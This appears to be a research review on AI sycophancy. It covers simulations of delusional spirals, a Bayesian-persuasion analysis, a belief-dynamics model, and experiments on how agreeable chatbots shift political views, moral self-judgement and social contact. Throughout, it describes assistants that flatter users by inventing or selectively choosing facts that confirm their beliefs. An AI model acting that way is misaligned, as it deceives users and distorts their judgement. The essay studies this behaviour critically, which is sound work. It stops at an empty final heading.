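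Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user reaches 99% confidence in a false view. In their set-up, a user who starts at 50% reaches that point after seeing twelve more facts for the false view than against it. The odds of a view are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so this user starts with odds of 1. A fact that points to the false view has a probability of 3/5 if that view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A fact that points the other way divides them by 1.5. After eleven more facts for the false view than against it, the odds are about 86 and the user is 98.9% sure. After twelve, they are about 130 and the user is 99.2% sure.

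With an impartial assistant this hardly ever happens. Four replies in ten point the wrong way, and the chance of those ever getting twelve ahead of the others is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. A sycophantic assistant changes how often replies point the wrong way:

| Chance that a reply supports the false view | User has just stated the false view | User has just stated the true view |
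|---|---|---|
| Impartial assistant | 40% | 40% |
| Always pleases, but only with true facts | 64% | 16% |
| Always pleases, and will make facts up | 100% | 0% |

In the middle row, the assistant never lies. When the user states the false view, the assistant can support it with a fact 64% of the time, because both of its facts point to the truth the other 36% (3/5 × 3/5). When the user states the true view, the assistant supports the false one only if both facts point to it, which happens 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5).

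An undecided user states each view half the time, so the false view gets support in 40% of replies (the average of 64% and 16%), the same as with the impartial assistant. Choosing pleasing facts therefore does no damage on average until the user begins to lean. A user who is 80% sure of the false view, perhaps after some unlucky early facts, states it 80% of the time and gets support for it in 54% of replies. The facts still tend to lead the user back to the truth until the user is about 71% sure of the false view, after which they tend to lead further away.

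Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. When the assistant could make facts up, the share of naive users who reached 99% confidence in the false view rose with π, from near zero to half. At π = 1 nothing in the replies comes from the world, so users are as likely to end up certain of the false view as of the true one. Under the model's rules, about 74% end up certain of the view they stated first. Chandra and colleagues attribute each user's final view to that first opinion, but an undecided user who states one view may well state the other in the next round.

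In the simulations, an assistant that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users. The sycophantic assistant misled significantly more users at every value of π above zero, so agreement did harm beyond that of the falsehoods alone. Restricting the sycophantic assistant to true facts lowered the rate at which users were misled, but that rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even when the assistant selected facts to please the user only one time in ten.

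This result matters because companies often try to make assistants reliable by having them look things up and cite sources. An assistant could pass any check of its individual statements and still mislead. Some definitions of sycophancy cover such replies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if it gives up independent judgment to affirm the user, with or without a factual error, and leaving out relevant alternatives can be enough.

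The work of Chandra and colleagues is a simulation, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls it a formal mathematical proof. It uses settings that they fixed arbitrarily, but they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. The value of π, the rate of sycophancy, matters a good deal. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% for real assistants, citing SycEval, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite the same study for a sycophancy rate of 58.2%, but add that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

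Neither figure measures π directly, but the difference between them affects whether a false belief lasts. If a naive user is already nearly certain of the false view and states it every time, an assistant that makes facts up will sustain that belief, on average, only if π is above about 17%. An assistant that sticks to true facts will do so only if π is above about 42%. Both assistants can therefore sustain a false belief indefinitely at 58%, but neither can at 14.7%, where a user who reaches 99% confidence through bad luck will tend to recover. Chandra and colleagues still count that user as a catastrophic case because they measure whether someone ever reaches 99%.

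### A user who knows the assistant flatters

An obvious remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues modelled an "informed" user who knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but doesn't know π. This user initially considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates beliefs about both π and H in each round. If the assistant agrees with everything, the user concludes that π is high and stops learning from the assistant's replies.

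A user who knows about the flattery could still learn from an assistant that always tries to please but reports only true facts. The assistant would agree with the user's stated view 84% of the time if that view were right and 64% of the time if it were wrong. Agreement should therefore multiply the odds that the view is right by 84/64, or about 1.3, where a naive user would multiply them by 1.5. Disagreement would be stronger evidence than usual, because the assistant disagrees only when both of its facts point the other way. One objection should shift the odds against the view by a factor of 2.25. If the assistant always tried to please and could make things up, the user would learn nothing from its agreement.

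The simulations gave these results:

| | Assistant may make facts up | Assistant reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises with π to 50%; above baseline from π = 0.1 | Lower, but still rises with π; above baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Much lower; above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, falling from 0.6 | Much lower than for naive users; above baseline from π = 0.2 |

Chandra and colleagues don't give the informed users' rates in their text, but the trade publication PPC Land points out that the vertical axis for those users stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Warning users therefore removed nearly all of the effect. News reports tend to stress that a warning fails to protect a perfect reasoner, which is true but misleading about how small the remaining effect is.

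Even a perfect reasoner who fully understands the assistant's methods can be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", a result from the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without more evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly reasons that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. The judge's beliefs are still right on average, since 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero average to the true rate of 30%, but the prosecutor has chosen how those beliefs are distributed across the defendants.

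An informed user's beliefs are right on average in the same sense, which limits how often the user can be confidently wrong. Suppose 9,900 informed users ask about a dangerous vaccine and 9,900 ask about a safe one. If they understand the assistant correctly, at least 99 in every 100 who become 99% sure of danger are correct. At most 9,900 can be correct, so at most 100 of the users asking about the safe vaccine, or about 1%, can become 99% sure that it is dangerous.

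That limit applies to the average over all the values of π that the user thought possible, so the rate can exceed it at some values if it is lower at others. A user who doesn't know π has to discount the assistant's agreement by an intermediate amount. This may be too little when the assistant flatters only some of the time and so looks fairly credible, whereas near-constant flattery is obvious. This fits the simulations with made-up facts, in which the rate fell once π reached 0.6. It also helps explain the counterintuitive result that informed users did worse with the truthful assistant than with the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect in a selection of true facts.

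The 1.5% figure is a best case, since it applies to a user who understands the assistant correctly and can do the calculation. A person who has read a warning but takes each reply more or less at face value is closer to the naive user. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) suggest a check that requires no calculation. The user starts several separate conversations about an undecided question, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the assistant's evidence favours whichever side the user leans toward, the assistant is probably sycophantic.

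### When agreement counts as a second opinion

In both models, the naive user mistakenly treats the assistant as an independent witness. Another person's agreement is usually a good reason to be more confident, provided that person could have disagreed. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who looks through a stack of copies of the same newspaper and takes each one as further confirmation of the headline. Followers who repeat whatever their guru says likewise provide no further confirmation of it.

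In Nguyen's next example, which is closer to the case of an AI assistant, someone who believes in the Paleo diet picks a group of trusted peers because they also believe in it. The members may each have reached that view on their own, but choosing them this way guaranteed that they would agree, so their agreement should count for much less. Nguyen calls the resulting false confidence "bootstrapped corroboration". A truthful assistant that picks facts to please the user creates a similar problem, because the user's own opinion determines which facts it reports.

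Philosophers disagree about how far to discount testimony that isn't independent. Alvin Goldman argued that it adds no weight. David Coady and Jennifer Lackey replied that it can, if the people who agree had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves, but their number still adds weight because they have good reason to believe the specialists they rely on. By this standard, an assistant's agreement deserves some weight if it would have disagreed with a user who was wrong. The multipliers worked out above measure that weight. The multiplier is 1.3 for an assistant that always pleases the user with true facts, and 1, which adds no weight, for one that always pleases and can make facts up.

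A user can count the same evidence twice even when the assistant isn't flattering them. Suppose the user tells the assistant about Maya's four days of silence, and the assistant correctly works out that she is 33% likely to dislike the user. The silence doubled the odds, and the user had already taken it into account. If the user treats the assistant's answer as new evidence, they will double the odds again, raising the probability to 50%. Asking once more and doing the same would raise it to 67%. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, define "pandering" as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent opinion beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. The assistant here isn't pandering, since it moved exactly as far as the evidence justified. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that some apparent flattery comes from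 models treating a user's words as evidence. That would be a better reason for agreeing, but the assistant would still be repeating the user's own opinion.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and flattery

People often say that a sycophantic assistant puts its user in an echo chamber. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term this way and contrasts the assistant with a social media feed. A feed mostly influences its reader, while an assistant and its user influence each other turn by turn. Nguyen uses the term more narrowly, for a group whose members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. In what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, those voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Hearing the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief, because members already have an explanation for why outsiders would say such things.

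The two formal models describe bubbles by these definitions, because their assistants leave out or replace unwelcome facts but never tell the user to distrust anyone else. Neither model covers an assistant that starts an echo chamber by telling the user "your coworkers are only sticking up for Maya." Nguyen also mentions an earlier account of "personal" echo chambers, which well-meaning people can build for themselves on subjects where no test can show who the experts are. Nguyen gives morality and aesthetics as examples. Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is a moral question of this kind, and Cheng and colleagues found in their tests that AI models readily affirm users on it.

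Philosophers have begun to write about flattery by AI, though some of this work exists mainly as talks. According to the announcement of a talk in Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Cody Turner argues that AI sycophancy is a vice in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle distinguished the obsequious person, who just wants to please, from the flatterer, who pleases for gain. Turner considers the problem unusually hard to solve because it stems from people's bias toward validation. *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a 2026 talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy, is about whether training on many people's preferences can give a model something like a collective vice, even though the model isn't an agent. Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter, whom Nautilus interviewed, argues that people "hallucinate with" chatbots, so the error comes from the exchange and not from the machine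 alone.

The formal results suggest that Turner's diagnosis is incomplete. The naive user in these models has no taste for validation and is still misled, though such a taste may well explain why companies end up with sycophantic assistants. It would therefore not be enough for people to stop wanting validation. They would also need to know that the replies depended on what they had said.

### What happens when the assumptions change

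Both models cut the user off from everything except the assistant. Ghosh and colleagues added outside evidence, in a model that follows the user's belief continuously. Let x be the natural logarithm of the odds on the false view, so that x is 0 at 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. In the simplest version, with no random noise and no initial leaning, x changes at the rate

−2r sinh(x) + ax − kμ

The first term pulls the user back toward indecision with strength r. The function sinh(x) is roughly x near zero and grows very fast further out. The second term is the flattery loop. Its strength a is the assistant's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's love of flattery, so the loop vanishes if either is zero. In the third term, μ is the quality of the evidence and k is the weight the user gives it.

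Without outside evidence, a user returns to 50% confidence when a is below 2r. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and the user moves toward one view or the other. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, the user settles at about 90% confidence. If that user holds the false view, raising kμ from zero to 0.9 lowers their confidence in it only to about 79%. Beyond 0.9, the false belief is no longer stable and the user switches to the true one. If real beliefs behaved like this, a friend who offered a little contrary evidence would seem to make no progress until the user suddenly changed their mind.

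The same equation shows why a selective but truthful assistant is harder to counter. Ghosh and colleagues represent such an assistant by biasing the evidence toward whatever the user already believes, so the third term reinforces the second. A user who attends more closely to the assistant's citations then becomes more fixed in that belief. The equation can also describe Nguyen's echo chamber. If a user has learned to distrust a source so thoroughly that k is negative, better evidence from that source pushes them further into the false belief.

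These are properties of an equation that Ghosh and colleagues chose without fitting it to anyone's behaviour. They also define an informed user as one who has almost no love of flattery, so that user is immune by definition. Chandra and colleagues instead worked out what an informed user would do.

The simpler numbers of Chandra and colleagues can be used to estimate how much outside evidence would change the mind of a naive user who is nearly certain of the false view. A truthful assistant that always pleases gives this user 64 confirmations and 36 contradictions in every 100 replies, a net gain of 28 for the false view. Of 100 impartial facts from elsewhere, 60 point to the truth and 40 away from it, a net loss of 20 for the false view. One outside fact per reply is too little to change this user's mind, but two would be enough. Against an assistant that always pleases and makes things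 up, it would take more than five. At a π of 60%, one outside fact per reply would be enough to counter the truthful assistant and three to counter the other. The models fit someone who talks to the assistant all night better than someone who briefly asks it about a colleague and then gets many outside facts at work the next day.

Both models also assume that the replies contain little information about the world that the user couldn't have predicted. Batista and Griffiths make the strongest version of this assumption, since all of their assistant's examples come from the user's hypothesis. A real assistant may agree too much and still mention something useful, such as that half the office has been off with flu. In the example with the 900 users, a user who wrongly insists that the colleague dislikes them would tend to become less sure if slightly more than half of the messages the assistant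 showed were real. An assistant can therefore flatter quite often without doing lasting damage if the rest of its replies are informative and honest.

Assuming that users take each reply as a new fact probably makes the models too pessimistic about some conversations. A reply such as "Yeah she's def not a fan lol" contains no fact, and a sensible person might give it almost no weight. If each agreeable reply multiplied a user's odds by only 1.1, the user would need 49 net confirmations instead of 12 to go from 50% to 99% confidence.

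What users choose to say may matter more than any of this. In the simulations, people start at 50% and state each view in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Someone who gives an outlandish idea a 1% chance would mention it once in a hundred rounds, and a sycophantic assistant would confirm their doubts in the other ninety-nine, so they would almost never spiral. But real users don't choose topics this way, and may ask about a strange idea repeatedly because it interests them. If an assistant confirmed the idea every time and the user took each reply at face value, 23 replies would bring them from 1% to 99%.

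Real conversations provide some evidence of a loop in which the user shapes the replies and the replies shape the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people who had expressed delusions. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. The logs can't rule out that something else, such as a worsening illness, drove both sides of the conversation, and findings from people who had expressed delusions may not apply to ordinary users. Testing whether agreement makes ordinary users overconfident requires giving some of them an agreeable assistant and others a different one.

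## Experiments on beliefs, certainty and moral self-judgment

Some experiments asked people about politics, where most participants already had a view. Others asked participants whether they had behaved badly in a quarrel. Talking to an assistant that agreed with them shifted both kinds of opinion, but it shifted people's judgments of their own conduct much further. In both cases, the size of the effect depends a good deal on what the comparison group talked to.

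### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. Three groups discussed gun control. The first used the default model, the second used a model instructed to validate and affirm their views, and the third used one instructed to question their views and open them to other perspectives. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs, to show how much the ratings change without a conversation about guns.

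Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it lowered certainty too. These shifts are small. If they were measured on a 100-point scale, someone who backed gun control at 75 would end a conversation with the agreeable chatbot just short of 78. But the conversation was brief, and people who use a chatbot every day have many. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the conversation, so we can't tell from them whether the shifts last or add up over repeated conversations.

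The default model did not raise extremity significantly, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. The experiment may have missed a small rise, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the headline figures, which come from a chatbot instructed to agree, as the effect of ordinary chatbots on political opinion.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched the model to GPT-5 and the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Summarizing all three experiments, Rathje and colleagues report that agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse.

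In these experiments, agreeable chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This may be a clearer sign of bad reasoning than the change in how extreme their views were, because having one's politics affirmed for a few minutes hardly seems to be evidence of one's empathy.

### Facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually both tells users they are right and supplies facts that support their side. The third experiment separated these two behaviors, using 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some agreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the participant. Some disagreeable chatbots argued from facts, while others only disagreed.

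When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who had talked to a disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Enjoyment followed a different pattern, and Rathje and colleagues attribute it to validation, so what people liked about the conversations was mostly not what changed their minds.

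This fits the formal models rather well. Chandra and colleagues showed in theory that an assistant can mislead a trusting user with true facts alone, if it picks the ones the user will like. The experiment comes closest to testing this with real people, and participants behaved somewhat like the naive user, since they regarded agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The result also supports the suspicion that bare agreement, such as "yeah she's def not a fan lol", has little influence, at least on subjects people have already thought about.

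But the experiment can't show that anybody was misled. Gun control has no agreed correct answer, and the disagreeable chatbot's facts were as one-sided as the agreeable chatbot's. If the disagreeable chatbot persuaded a participant to moderate a well-founded opinion, the experiment would count that participant as less extreme, and so as a success.

### Judging one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues, who counted how often models endorse users' actions, also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to find out what those endorsements do. (Accounts that give the number as 1,604 rely on the version that Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, before they added the experiment they call study 2b.)

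Two of the experiments used vignettes. Each participant imagined having written one of four posts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants didn't know the forum's verdict. They read one reply, which either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise make amends.

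Study 3 was closer to ordinary use. Eight hundred people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Cheng and colleagues matched the agreeable model's endorsement rate to that of commercial systems, which makes it the more realistic of the two.

The averages below are approximate. They follow from the differences and percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues published.

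| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Study 2a (vignettes, 804 people) | Study 2b (vignettes, 801 people) | Study 3 (live chat, 800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the right", after disapproval | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| "In the right", after endorsement | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Willing to repair, after disapproval | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Willing to repair, after endorsement | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

In the vignettes, the average participant's self-rating fell on the "in the wrong" side of the midpoint after a disapproving reply and on the "in the right" side after an endorsing one. The gap between the two groups was only about half as large in the live chat as in study 2a (1.04 points against 2.04). In the table, ratings after endorsement are nearly the same across all three experiments, so the smaller gap comes mainly from the ratings after disapproval. People seem to have been swayed more by criticism of something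 they had only imagined doing than by criticism of something they had really done.

They may have had good reason to resist. A forum had judged the vignettes, which gives some basis for calling the endorsed participants wrong, but nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts, and some of those participants must have been in the right. When the disapproving model talked one of them into an apology they didn't owe, this counted as greater willingness to repair. The live chat therefore shows that a model's verdict changes how people see their own behaviour, by about a sixth of the scale, but not which group saw it more accurately.

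Endorsement had a smaller effect on participants' willingness to repair the relationship, with a difference of about half a point in the live chat (95% CI 0.22 to 0.75). This measured intentions, and people often intend to apologise but don't. Cheng and colleagues also analysed what participants wrote to the other person, which is a little closer to behaviour. After disapproval, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after endorsement. That is a large difference, though writing a letter for an experiment is much easier than apologising to a colleague.

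The agreeable replies mentioned or considered the other person's point of view significantly less often, which is one possible mechanism for their effect. If so, endorsement works partly by leaving out the other side, as selected facts do in politics. Cheng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and they didn't vary the other person's perspective separately from the verdict, so the omission could also be a by-product of the verdict.

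A chatbot's verdict on a quarrel moves people much further than its views on guns, perhaps because most adults have heard the arguments about gun control for years. A participant reading a vignette has known about the dispute for a few minutes and has only the story and the reply to go on. Someone wondering whether they were unfair to Maya is in between, because they know the history but have probably heard only their own side of it.

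### Tone and stated source

Study 2a also varied the tone of the replies. Half the participants read a warm, informal, human-sounding reply and half read a neutral, machine-like one. Tone didn't significantly change how far people felt in the right, how willing they were to make amends, or the effect of endorsement on either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right for the styles they tested, but the warm reply was the same for everyone who read it, so the experiment didn't test an assistant that copies the particular user's way of writing.

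In study 2b, participants again read the neutral-toned replies, all written by models, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, by about a point on the seven-point scale for moral trust, but the label made no significant difference to their judgments of the dispute. This suggests that telling users that advice comes from an AI may not protect them from its influence.

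Participants who thought the adviser more objective showed larger effects of endorsement on both ratings. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often described agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But the researchers asked participants how objective the adviser seemed rather than assigning them to see it as objective, so the results don't show that users would be safer if they stopped thinking of chatbots as neutral. People who have just accepted a flattering verdict may well call its source objective for that reason.

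### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and had no group that talked to a neutral assistant or to no assistant. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's scores and how much from criticism lowering them. The political experiments did have a control group. If the rise of 2.68 points and the fall of 2.28 are both measured from that group, the gap between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots was almost 5 points, and disagreement accounted for nearly half of it. Nobody knows whether the gap divides the same way in the experiments on quarrels.

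Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit endorsement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instruction about which side to take, and a second pass removed any validating or affirming language. In a preregistered experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to an agreeable model blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

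Two explanations could reconcile this with the results of Cheng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this experiment. Perhaps most of the effect in the earlier studies came from the disapproving replies, and flattery by itself does little. Or perhaps people read even a carefully neutral reply as taking their side, in which case both groups were flattered and comparing them would show no difference. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. A group that thought about its conflict for the same length of time without an assistant would help to decide between these explanations.

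In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was the default model, and two flattered users to different degrees. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the version made no significant difference to how often they did so. Opinions moved away from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 26% to 28% of discussions with the others. Rathje and colleagues would expect a difference in this direction, but Naveed and Fain present these figures only as description.

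Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. It fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most flattering version, so more flattery did not consistently mean fewer drops in confidence. The evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Talking a subject through may make people surer, whoever they talk to. If so, some of the 4.04 points in Rathje and colleagues' certainty figure could come simply from discussing gun control, since their control group talked about pets.

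### The exchange in *Science*

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues establish a causal effect. Meng questioned the human baseline, however, because popular forum comments and expert answers may not resemble what people hear in real life. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng adds that humans are also likely to flatter each other, and that making models less agreeable could reduce the perceived empathy that leads people to use them.

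In their response, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. They defend the judgment of strangers with no stake in the dispute as one reasonable standard, since many users see the assistant as that kind of outsider. They say it is an open question whether friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

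Meng's objection is stronger against the survey of models than against the experiments. The claim that models endorse users too often requires a standard for how often they should. The experiments only compared people who read different replies, so a different human baseline wouldn't change their results. It could change the practical implications, though. A user whose alternative is a flattering friend would gain little by giving up a flattering chatbot, since in Study 2b the same endorsement had as much effect when participants believed a person had written it.

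### Three weeks of conversations

All the experiments so far took place in a single session or a few discussions on one occasion. The longest test of agreement itself is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each, on personal topics they picked from a list of sixteen. The researchers wrote the topics to make flattery risky. In each, the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

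On the measures closest to reasoning, the agreeable assistant did no detectable harm compared with the neutral one. Its users felt no more certain of their perspective after each session. By the end, the two groups were practically identical in intellectual humility (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations), and users of the agreeable assistant were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person (0.06 standard deviations, well within chance). They rated themselves more favourably relative to specific people in their lives than the neutral group did, but this difference (0.11 standard deviations) was not statistically significant.

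The agreeable assistant's users were more certain than those who had the challenging assistant. So whether flattery appeared to increase certainty depended on the comparison group, even within a single trial. The null result on self-rating also contrasts with the inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found after one short conversation. That inflation may be a brief lift in mood that fades before a final survey, or it may depend on talking about politics. The two studies also used different comparison groups.

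Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. This is weak evidence against the spirals in the formal models, because the trial wasn't designed to produce one. The software erased the chat history after every conversation, and participants worked from a list of topics, whereas the simulated users kept returning to one question. A fairer test would have people spend three weeks discussing one grievance with an assistant that has memory, though ethics approval would be harder to get.

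Participants' feelings about other people did change. Those with the agreeable assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the assistant was 0.37 points smaller. They did not spend less time with others. In a separate one-session experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to an agreeable model felt more strongly that they had already discussed their situation enough, and expected that it would take more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them.

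These social effects bear on the search for contrary evidence. A friend who was at the meeting can say that Maya has been short with everybody since Tuesday, and the assistant can't. A user who feels that the subject is closed is less likely to ask that friend. The effects are small, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the feeling of having talked enough but didn't check whether people then kept quiet.

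Random assignment also can't fully isolate the effects of longer use, because people decide for themselves how much to chat. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which the chatbot version people received had no significant effect. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking.

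## Experiments that separate matching a user's manner from sharing the user's view

Most of the experiments described so far compared chatbots that agreed with people to chatbots that didn't, so they can't isolate the effect of copying a person's way of writing. Cheng and colleagues varied tone but didn't fit it to the individual reader. Other researchers have tried matching people's style or personality, and some varied the chatbot's opinions separately in the same experiment.

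### Copying a user's style

Brandt and Wang tested the assumption that a chatbot feels more personal if it mirrors the user's phrasing. In their preregistered experiment, 162 American adults each chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. For about half of them, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, before every reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a new instruction, such as to sound casual and sociable. Participants didn't know which version they had.

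People who had the fixed style were more satisfied than people who had the adaptive one, by about a third of a standard deviation, and found the chatbot more personal and more humanlike. They also rated it as more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the chatbot that actually adapted. Trust and rapport did not differ significantly.

Brandt and Wang hypothesize that this happens because people expect a conversational partner to keep roughly the same character. A chatbot that turns brisk after a brisk message and chatty after a chatty one may seem erratic to a user who doesn't know why its voice keeps changing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the persona's stability separately.

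The adaptive chatbot also didn't match its users much better than the fixed one did, and their average language style matching scores were not significantly different. The fixed chatbot's score declined over the conversation, and the adaptive chatbot gained on it by about 0.006 per turn, or 0.06 over ten turns on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason may be that the software measured function words but then gave instructions about tone, and a model instructed to sound casual won't necessarily use articles at the same rate as the user. The experiment therefore shows that one way of adapting style failed to please people, but it can't show that close matching puts them off.

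The evidence that adaptation did harm is also weaker than it looks. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes and found three significant, with p-values from .009 to .046. None of the three stays significant if we apply a standard correction for testing seven outcomes at once, which they use elsewhere in the paper. Mirroring still didn't produce the benefits that designers expected, at least in one short chat with one small model.

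Users have responded better to other kinds of matching. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites research in which multilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages the way they did. That kind of adaptation is much easier to notice than a change in how often a chatbot writes "the".

### Feeling similar and being similar

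If people don't notice when a chatbot's style measurably matches their own, perhaps what matters is whether it feels similar to them. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between 39 crowdworkers and two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. The researchers gave the models instructions to match the worker's style, instructions to differ from it, or neither. Workers then rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.75 for the emotional conversations and 0.67 for the others.

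Workers rated the chatbot about as similar to themselves whether it was instructed to match their style or to differ from it. In the emotional conversations, GPT-4o averaged 3.59 out of 5 for similarity when instructed to match and 3.60 when instructed to differ, compared with 2.61 when given no instruction about style. In the conversations about topics, the instruction to match raised ratings by only 0.15 points for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama compared with the instruction to differ. People may therefore feel that a chatbot talked like them because they enjoyed the conversation, rather than enjoying it because the chatbot wrote as they do.

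Numaya and colleagues also had three outsiders rate each of 96 conversations. The outsiders' similarity ratings had no significant relationship with how much the workers liked the conversation or how similar the workers felt the chatbot was. But the outsiders agreed with one another about style no better than chance, so their average rating was mostly noise and could hardly have correlated with anything. Numaya and colleagues conclude that participants and outsiders perceive different aspects of style, which may be right, but these ratings are weak evidence for it.

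In one conversation, a worker began rather formally, the chatbot answered with "Ah" and "huh", and the worker gradually loosened up. The outsiders rated the pair's similarity 4.33, while the worker rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the worker remembered having to adjust to the chatbot, while the outsiders noticed that the two ended up sounding alike. A similarity score calculated from the text also misses the worker's adjustment if it doesn't track who adjusted to whom.

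*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) measured how much people relied on an agent that used their own variety of English, as well as how they rated it. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, speakers of African American English relied slightly more on an agent that wrote standard American English (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations). For users of Queer slang, the difference wasn't significant. The study therefore doesn't support the fear that matching a user's style makes them rely more on an assistant. It doesn't settle the question for subtler matching, though, because the agent used a group's dialect rather than copying the individual user, which could come across as a caricature.

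### Sharing an opinion or a personality

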